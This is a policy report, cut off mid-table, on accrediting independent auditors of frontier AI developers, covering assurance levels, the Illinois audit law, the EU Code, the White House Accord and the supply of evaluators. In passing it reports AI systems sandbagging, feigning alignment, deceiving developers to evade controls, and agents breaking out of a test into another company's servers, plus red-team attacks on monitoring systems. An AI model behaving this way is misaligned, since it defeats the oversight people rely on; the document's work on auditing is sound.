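# Accrediting independent auditors of frontier AI: how many are needed, what they must know and who recognises their work

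## What accreditation of AI auditors means

Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body with the authority to give it, that an organisation is competent to carry out specified audits or tests. Medical laboratories and product-testing houses commonly hold it, but most organisations that examine frontier AI developers (companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art) do not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found a growing field of third-party testing at the end of 2025, but no auditing of such companies in the full sense. The paper sets out a detailed plan for the profession. Some of its 48 authors work at organisations that could seek accreditation, so they may have an interest in the terms it proposes.

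The gap became a practical problem in 2026, when legislators began to require outside checks by law and developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Whoever sets up a regime to carry out such promises must decide how many auditors are needed, what skills they must have, and whose recognition makes their conclusions count.

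### From a developer's claim to the body behind the accreditor

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any domain. Its evidence included an internal survey of how people used the model.

METR (2026), an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, then reviewed the argument in May with access to non-public material. Its reviewers found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it could do the research alone. They would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence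 alone, but they accepted it because METR's own later tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports of the model automating any key domain. The reviewers could report that the conclusion was right but the evidence for it inadequate, a useful finding that no test score could have provided.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there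 were redactions, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

That reader needs an accreditor who can inspect the auditor's methods, staff and full records, and withdraw recognition if the work is poor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would set baseline standards, grant and revoke accreditation, and fine auditors or refer them for enforcement after serious violations. They suggest that one way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with equivalent access.

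People also need a reason to trust the accreditor, which backing from a government or an international body can provide. In the proposal, governments give final approval to the accreditor's standards, and several of them can appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB coordinates with audit regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions. In the Anthropic example, METR had no accreditor above it, and no government or international body backing one. That January, Brundage and colleagues had described both levels of oversight as institutions still to be built.

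### Why a testing laboratory is not automatically an auditor

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a signed conclusion. Evaluations supply part of its evidence. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of models or of the organisations that run them.)

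The difference matters because a laboratory can test a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. An evaluator may test the well-behaved flagship product while a riskier research model runs inside the company with wider permissions. The developer may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so that people use a different system from the one the evaluator tested. Or the public product may have strong safeguards while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stored on a poorly secured server, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

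METR's team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude and reported on this in March 2023. When some people took METR for an auditor, it replied on the Alignment Forum that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. The tests took place under a nondisclosure agreement, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. The access was also too limited for an audit. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the GPT-4 tests that the evaluators could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones they saw. METR added that its priority was the science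 of evaluations, and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed at that.

None of those reasons concerned METR's technical skill. A laboratory can run excellent tests, but an audit also requires standing, access and the freedom to report.

Some of the obstacles have shrunk since that statement. METR publishes reviews that criticise the developer's evidence, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at their lowest level of assurance. But the arrangement remains voluntary. After a pilot with several companies, METR asked in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR says in *How we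 recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

### Accreditation, certification, registration and licensing

People who write about AI auditing do not always distinguish accreditation from certification. An auditor is accredited when an authoritative body has examined it and found it competent for a stated kind of work. Certification is a statement by an auditor or a certification body that a company, product or person meets a standard, and it usually concerns whoever the auditor examined. For example, a manufacturer that pays Underwriters Laboratories to test a lamp is seeking certification, while another body that vouches for the laboratory's ability to test lamps is accrediting it.

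Registration is entry on an official list, and the keeper of the list need not test anyone's competence. A regulator can still use the list to find auditors, but a developer can advertise that a "registered auditor" examined its models, and customers may assume that the auditor's competence was tested when it was not. A licence is legal permission to do the work. An auditor who works without one either breaks the law or produces a report that has no legal standing. A legislature can link these schemes, for instance by licensing only accredited firms, but it can also license firms on other grounds, and an accredited firm may not need a licence.

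Individual auditors count towards accreditation mainly through certification. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates for auditors, starting with the basics of AI systems, audit method and ethics, with special endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. An organisation could then earn accreditation based partly on its certified staff and partly on its quality-control system.

An accreditor can only test competence at a specified task, which is a problem for auditing frontier AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", at least for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about that risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful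 model might try to undermine human control. She recommends making the evidence public, because standards cannot develop from judgments that outsiders cannot examine.

Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that openness alone is not enough, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They seem right, because some of the details would help an attacker, but this does not fully answer Cotra's objection. An accreditor can already check whether an auditor is independent, keeps proper records and knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it cannot yet say what a competent audit of loss-of-control risk involves. An accreditation that implied it could would mislead people.

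### The four AI Assurance Levels

Part of the remedy is to state how much confidence an audit can support, because a label such as "embedded" does not specify how much access the assessors had. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work inside the company by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

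Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which depend largely on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can query a model and read its answers. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as logs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. The table gives the main conditions at each level, and each level includes the access from the levels below it.

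| Level | Duration | Access | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with its written reasoning visible and safety filters that auditors can switch off; some internal documents; key staff | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | One or more accredited organisations, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility and may hire specialists |
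| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several accredited auditors, with pay from a source other than the developer; an oversight body reads the unredacted reports |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure; inspection of physical sites at short notice | Accredited lead auditors and many subcontractors, probably with government involvement and security clearances |

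At AAL-1 the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working code to exploit a security flaw, as well as glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They will miss abilities that only skilled prompting or further training would reveal, and they cannot detect systems or training runs that the company has not disclosed. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. The paper acknowledges that audit standards in some other fields would not recognise this as an audit.

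AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one the public uses, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. This should expose negligence, selective reporting of favourable results, and departures from policy in the areas they examine. They will miss problems in areas they did not sample, and they will miss sophisticated fraud because they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

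At AAL-3, auditors largely no longer need that assumption. They see all major training runs and deployments, and continuous accounting of the company's computing power should reveal any large run it has not disclosed. Auditors would detect most concealment, but a developer that tampers with the monitoring equipment, or several parties colluding, could still defeat them.

The standard for AAL-4 comes from the verification of arms-control treaties. Auditors assume that a well-resourced company will cheat at every opportunity, and they should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a system without safeguards. They could still miss cheating that relies on entirely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

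The authors think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if significant investment began soon, but said both dates were uncertain. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably falls between those two. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes about 11 weeks of internal data and employee interviews, which resembles AAL-2 in length and depth. But the assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, whereas AAL-2 also covers the company's safety practices more broadly.

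Accreditation first appears on the scale at AAL-2. The authors expected that level to be ready by early to mid-2026 if standard methods and protections for intellectual property were in place, but they list a programme to accredit its auditors as a separate task for the field. A government that wants AAL-2 audits of the leading developers before such a programme exists will have to recognise some auditors provisionally, based on evidence it collects itself.

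## Setting the workload: who is audited, on what and how often

Before a government provisionally recognises auditors, it needs to know how much work it has for them. A rule that requires six companies to be audited once a year creates six audits a year, but one that covers every model they release and every major update can create dozens, many urgent because a company is waiting to launch.

By early December 2026, the demand for outside checks came mainly from a law in Illinois, a code of practice in the European Union and a voluntary accord at the White House. All three cover overlapping groups of companies but give the auditor different things to examine.

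### Illinois: a binding audit from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires them of "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the computing total, so a company can pass the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. A well-funded start-up with almost no sales would be exempt, whatever the size of its model.

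From 1 January 2028 each of these companies must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the company's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds the company watches for, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of models inside the company. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the company may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies. The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the company substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish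 a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Act is less clear about how much model testing this involves. On a narrow reading, the auditor checks that the company wrote a framework, followed it and filed the right documents, which takes interviews and reading. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with that ban has to assess whether the company's evidence supported its statements about its models, and may need to repeat some of its tests. The Act does not settle which reading is right, and the difference could be several months of technical work per audit.

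The Act's rules on who may audit are brief. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so might gain from a formal profession, pointed out in The Korea Times that the Act creates no licence, certificate or registry for auditors and no board to discipline them. They also think it rules out evaluation laboratories that have research relationships with developers. Their reading goes further than the text, which bans financial interests without defining them and does not mention research. In practice, each developer will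 judge whether its auditor qualifies, and the state's attorney general can challenge the choice only afterwards.

The first reports may arrive late. The duties to have a framework and to retain an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, and auditors will probably do most of the work in the second half of the year. A company that first qualifies after the start date comes under the audit duty 90 days later. Because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, some of these companies will qualify on 1 January and then compete for auditors in the same few months.

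Some evidence will exist before then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The date table in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start of incident reporting, but the Act applies that date only to the framework and the audit. If incident reporting does start in 2027, the first auditors should be able to read a year of reports.

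The audit is mandatory, but the penalties for skipping it are small. A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which is less than 1% of yearly revenue even for the smallest company covered. Congress could also override the requirement by passing the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on third-party auditing. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants stronger state rules to survive.

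California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, add no audits to this workload. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says both laws have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* likewise says they lack Illinois's annual third-party audit. Developers may hire outside evaluators to support what they publish under these laws, but they don't have to.

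### The European Union: an outside test of each new model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to assessing the model for systemic risks before it goes on the market, using both their own tests and tests by qualified independent evaluators.

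The commitment has two exceptions. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore reduces the amount of evaluation the Code requires, so the number of evaluations signatories commission may understate how many the Code's drafters wanted.

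Signatories must also update their report on a model when something materially undermines their reasons for thinking its risks acceptable. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. An update may require new outside tests. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds every developer that puts such a model on the EU market. A company that has not signed must show compliance in some other way, which need not involve an outside evaluator.

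This work falls short of an audit, even though it draws on many of the same specialists.

### The White House Accord: an auditor by the end of December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, each company commits to monitoring its models during training and deployment, with an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls work as intended, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

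The Accord has no legal force. It sets no qualifications for the auditor, no standard of independence, no method of testing, no duty to publish and no interval between audits for any of its four layers. A company can also satisfy it by using a testing laboratory, because the text says "or evaluator". Signatories are to meet regularly to work out standards, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a common method may come later.

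CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to audit against. If auditors start before those standards are in place, their early work will be closer to evaluation than to audit, unless they choose their own criteria.

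OpenAI is using its four embedded assessors to help fill the role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that their work supports its commitments under the Accord. Under this approach one company has several narrow engagements, and it is not clear that any of the four assessors will give an opinion on its controls as a whole.

The federal government also reviews some models before release, under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order of 2 June. The government does this vetting itself, so it creates no direct work for independent auditors, but it may add a step to every launch. Auditors cannot easily plan for it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the details, and the signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter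 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) were still asking for them in September. Several bills in Congress would make independent audits compulsory, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's survey of frontier AI rules, *United States*.

### How many developers this covers

Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model, so any count of companies by name is partly inferred. According to the National Law Review's article on Illinois, the Act is expected to cover only a handful of developers. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts' projections of a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations in 2026, about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Several of those models will belong to the same company.

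The table combines the Accord's signatories with the companies that had signed the Code's safety chapter by August 2025. The judgements about Illinois are estimates based on each company's size and position in the industry.

| Developer | Illinois audit | White House Accord | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very likely | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Very likely | Signed | Signed |
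| OpenAI | Very likely | Signed | Signed |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Very likely | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Very likely | Signed | Declined |
| Nvidia | Possible | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | Possible | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Possible | Not signed | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Doubtful | Not signed | Signed |

It is fairly safe to plan for five developers in Illinois, or eight if Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have each trained a large enough model. All three easily pass the revenue test, so only the computing threshold is in doubt. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing of the Accord but did not sign it.

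Chinese developers are the largest uncertainty. On Mondaq's reading, the state laws apply to any company whose models people in the state can use, which could include Alibaba and ByteDance. Outsiders can't easily establish whether these companies have passed 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois might struggle to make them hire an auditor. A planner could reasonably leave them out of the first year's estimate and include them in a high scenario.

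An official count of large frontier developers should exist soon. From 1 January 2027, they must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state's emergency management agency must publish the names of those that file. The list will omit any company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold, but it will be better evidence than this table.

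### One model, one system or the whole company

If auditors examine each model separately, their workload grows with the number of models, which could pass 200 by 2030 on Mondaq's figures. If they examine companies instead, it grows with the number of developers, perhaps five to eight at first. Auditing a company takes much longer than auditing a model, but one inspection of how the company stores its weights covers all its models.

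A deployed system lies between the two. It consists of a model and the filters, tools and permissions around it in a product. Testing systems gives the best evidence about what users will encounter. It also produces the most work, because one model can be used in many systems, and a coding agent and a chatbot built on the same model may need separate tests.

Brundage argued for auditing the company in a conversation summarised in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. One reason is what he calls the Volkswagen problem, after the car maker whose engines ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. A developer could similarly give evaluators a specially prepared model. An auditor would have little chance of noticing this from the model alone, but could inspect the company's records to check what it actually runs. The risk in company audits is that the auditor approves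 well-kept procedures and never finds out that a model is dangerous. Illinois has chosen company audits, so its auditors will need to test at least a sample of models and systems to draw any conclusions about danger.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to fit into an audit workload. Under the Illinois Act, a company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party, so a model used only internally requires no transparency report. The company's framework must still cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the company must send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. The annual auditor can therefore examine how the company handles such a model. In the EU, the duties depend mainly on putting a model on the market, so a developer that keeps its strongest system for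 its own research may not have to get any outside evaluation of it.

### Checks between audits and findings that lapse

Yearly audits suit a company's governance better than its models. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose continuous evaluation, which means checking a company between formal audits and checking some parts more often than others.

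Governance and safety culture change slowly enough that auditors can review them thoroughly once a year. They can ask who has the authority to stop a release, whether anyone has used that authority, and what happened to staff who raised concerns.

Releases and serious incidents need a review when they happen. Large training runs probably do too, because a model can become dangerous, and employees can start to rely on it, well before the company sells it. For example, ITPro reports that METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

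It is hard to decide which events are serious enough to require an outside review. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If 80 incidents fell within one year and each led to an outside review, a single company would need more than one review a week. The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident would exclude most minor failures, since it generally requires injury, death or another catastrophic harm. Even without such harm, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A definition this narrow keeps the workload manageable but would exclude many near misses that an auditor could learn from.

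Automated monitoring covers what changes from day to day. An auditor's software might send the public version of a model the same few hundred test requests every night, compare the answers with those recorded during the audit, and check that the filters and tool permissions still have the same settings. The software can detect a change, but a person usually has to decide whether it matters. Monitoring also needs a standing connection to the developer's systems, which Illinois does not require. Illinois also lets companies forbid auditors to copy or remove materials.

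An audit finding protects readers only if it expires when it stops being true. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one fails. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model does not give useful help with cyberattacks as long as a particular filter is running and the model cannot execute code. If the developer then connects a tool that executes code, the finding lapses until someone repeats the relevant tests. A finding on how the company stores the model's weights can stand, because the new tool does not affect storage.

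A material change is hard to define. If every small update counts, most findings will have lapsed at any given moment and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. If the developer writes the definition, it may count too few changes. Illinois comes close to allowing this, because the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modified model needs new disclosures. The Act also has no rule for when findings lapse, so an audit report from December stays on the company's website through the following year whatever the company changes. Without a change in the law, an accreditor could require auditors to state in their reports the conditions under which their findings lapse.

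### One developer's year

Suppose that in 2028 a developer is subject to the Illinois Act and has signed both the Code and the Accord. It releases a new frontier model in March and gives that model new tools and further training in June. In July it begins its largest training run so far. It releases another new frontier model in September and has a serious incident in October.

| When | Outside work | Basis |
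|---|---|---|
| January to February | Assessment of internal controls | Accord; voluntary, and the yearly interval is an assumption |
| March | Evaluation of the new model | EU Code |
| June | New tests of the risks that the modification affects; earlier findings lapse | EU Code, if the change undermines the earlier assessment |
| July | Review of the safeguards and monitoring on the training run | Good practice; no duty |
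| September | Evaluation of the second new model | EU Code |
| October | Review of the incident and of any findings it puts in doubt | Good practice; Illinois requires a report to the state within 72 hours but no outside review |
| September to December | Compliance audit of the company | Illinois; binding |
| All year | Automated monitoring | Good practice; no duty |

Outsiders do seven separate pieces of work during the year, in addition to the monitoring. US law requires only one of them. The quarterly summaries on internal use don't add to the count, because the developer writes them and the Illinois auditor can sample them at the end of the year. The developer could reduce the total to six by having one firm do the Accord assessment and the Illinois audit together.

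With five to eight developers, the Illinois requirement alone comes to five to eight audits a year. If every developer had the full calendar, the total would be 35 to 56 engagements, but these would vary too much in size to convert directly into a number of staff. The number of releases affects the total most. A developer that launched a new model every month, instead of two a year, would need 17 engagements, or fewer if some models qualified for the Code's exception for similarly safe models.

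The number of evaluators needed depends on when the work falls as well as how much there is. In this calendar the second release, the incident and the Illinois audit all fall between September and December, and other developers may be busy in the same months. A compliance audit can usually wait a few weeks, but an evaluation that has to finish before a launch cannot. A regime therefore needs enough evaluators for its busiest month, and some of them will have less to do the rest of the year.

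## Counting the evaluators who already do this work

Nobody keeps an official list of the people who can evaluate frontier models, so a planner has to estimate the number from staff pages, funding notices and announcements of particular engagements. The organisations that do this work probably employ a few hundred people in all, a large share of them in government. The largest outside teams that developers have announced hosting in their offices have six members each.

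### Who tests frontier models

METR is the easiest to count. It has about 35 employees and offers pay of up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard, which drew on an interview that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gave to Business Insider in the summer of 2026. The pay figure is the top of the $285,548 to $503,116 range in Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job-board copy of an advertisement from March. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus its leaders and policy team, which roughly matches the reported headcount.

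METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That would pay for all 35 employees for more than three years, assuming each costs $600,000 a year, excluding computing. The donors include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although Barnes was open to them within limits in an earlier fundraising appeal, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*.

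METR specialises in the risk that developers lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. From January to early November 2026 it listed eight reviews or tests of a particular company's models, risk reports or monitoring. The total rises to 11 with its cross-company risk report, its October study at Anthropic and its inquiry into the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the 11 were small. In one, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system with which Anthropic monitors its own agents. In another, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, did much the same at OpenAI. The full calendar for five to eight developers would need 35 to 56 engagements a year, and METR's staff also do their own research.

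The other specialists are harder to count, and their engagements indicate capacity better than a list of names does. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Its *Scheming research* records tests of Meta's Muse Spark in May and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risk. Transluce examines how models behave and the quality of tests of that behaviour, while Goodfire, a company, studies what happens inside a model as it runs. Vals AI mainly sells benchmarks of how well models do professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Its staff could help measure a model's abilities, but benchmarking gives them little practice in judging a developer's internal controls.

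Governments employ the largest group of evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, according to the European Commission, but many of them are lawyers, economists and policy specialists. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These figures are old for such a fast-changing field, so a planner should ask each institute for current ones.

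| Organisation | Main work | Size or visible commitment |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control; what agents can do alone | About 35 staff (summer 2026) |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and sabotage | Six people at OpenAI (from November 2026) |
| Transluce | Model behaviour and the quality of tests | Six-week engagement at OpenAI (from November 2026) |
| SecureBio | Biological risk | Review of one chapter of an Anthropic report (October 2026) |
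| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Researchers at OpenAI, number not given (from November 2026) |
| UK AISI | Government testing and research | More than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| US CAISI | Government testing and standards | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) |
| EU AI Office | Enforcement of the AI Act | More than 125 staff, only some of them evaluators (2025) |

Adding up the rows would overstate supply. UK AISI funds and works with METR, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical help assessing loss-of-control risk, so two of the three public bodies partly rely on the same 35 people. Evaluators also hire from one another. Ryan Greenblatt, long a researcher at Redwood, now appears on METR's staff page, which strengthens METR but doesn't enlarge the field.

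Government staff have their own testing to do, and a private auditor cannot borrow them at will, but they could fill a gap at the start. Representative Sara Jacobs told the AI news outlet Transformer that a bill she is drafting with Don Beyer would have the government do some of the auditing until enough private auditors exist (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*).

### The general assurance trade

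Policy papers cite a much larger figure. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance and employed 12,572 people, about 360 times the staff of METR. A planner who treated all these people as frontier auditors would conclude that there was no shortage.

The 524 firms counted sell AI assurance, which is a different trade from auditing frontier AI developers. Only 84 specialised in it, and the rest sold it alongside other business. Much of the work helps companies show, for instance, that a hiring tool they use treats applicants fairly or that their chatbot handles personal data lawfully. People who do this well know how to read records, interview staff and test whether a company follows its own rules, and an Illinois auditor will need all of these skills. But few of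 them have tried to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, or had access to an unreleased model.

The large professional firms work mostly in this wider trade. Their total headcount is a poor guide to what they could offer, because a firm with hundreds of thousands of employees may have only a small group able to test a frontier model. Accenture has begun to move into frontier evaluation through Faculty, an AI business it owns. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic was working with Faculty on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Other firms could follow by buying or hiring a specialist team, but this too would only move existing evaluators around unless the firms recruited from outside the field.

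### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR the deepest access that any frontier developer has announced for an outside evaluator. Reuters reported that Anthropic, in a post of 15 October, said six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Outside those categories, according to Infobae, Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

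METR may publish its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two have defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. But the heavy redactions in METR's October study show that even a narrowly defined category can cover most of what an outside reader would want to see.

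METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of a system with three levels:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | No evaluator named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

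SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic described its partnerships, other than the one with METR, as at an early stage, and was also in talks with Hugging Face.

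According to Infobae, Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs four things: the expertise to notice when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model is pretending to be aligned; financial and operational independence; access that extends to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work; and freedom to publish. First-tier evaluators lack that freedom, since Anthropic can stop them from publishing. A regulator could therefore treat their work as useful expert advice, but should not count it towards the supply of independent audits.

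The terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's post, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access.

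The arrangement also occupies evaluators. Anthropic shares its confidential material only with the six, under enforceable agreements. The rest of METR's staff, including those who collaborate with the company on other projects, take no part in the work. About one in six METR employees therefore has knowledge that the rest cannot use, and five such teams would require 30 people.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

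OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November. It engaged four organisations to look at separate questions, whereas Anthropic gave one team broad access. The terms below come from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
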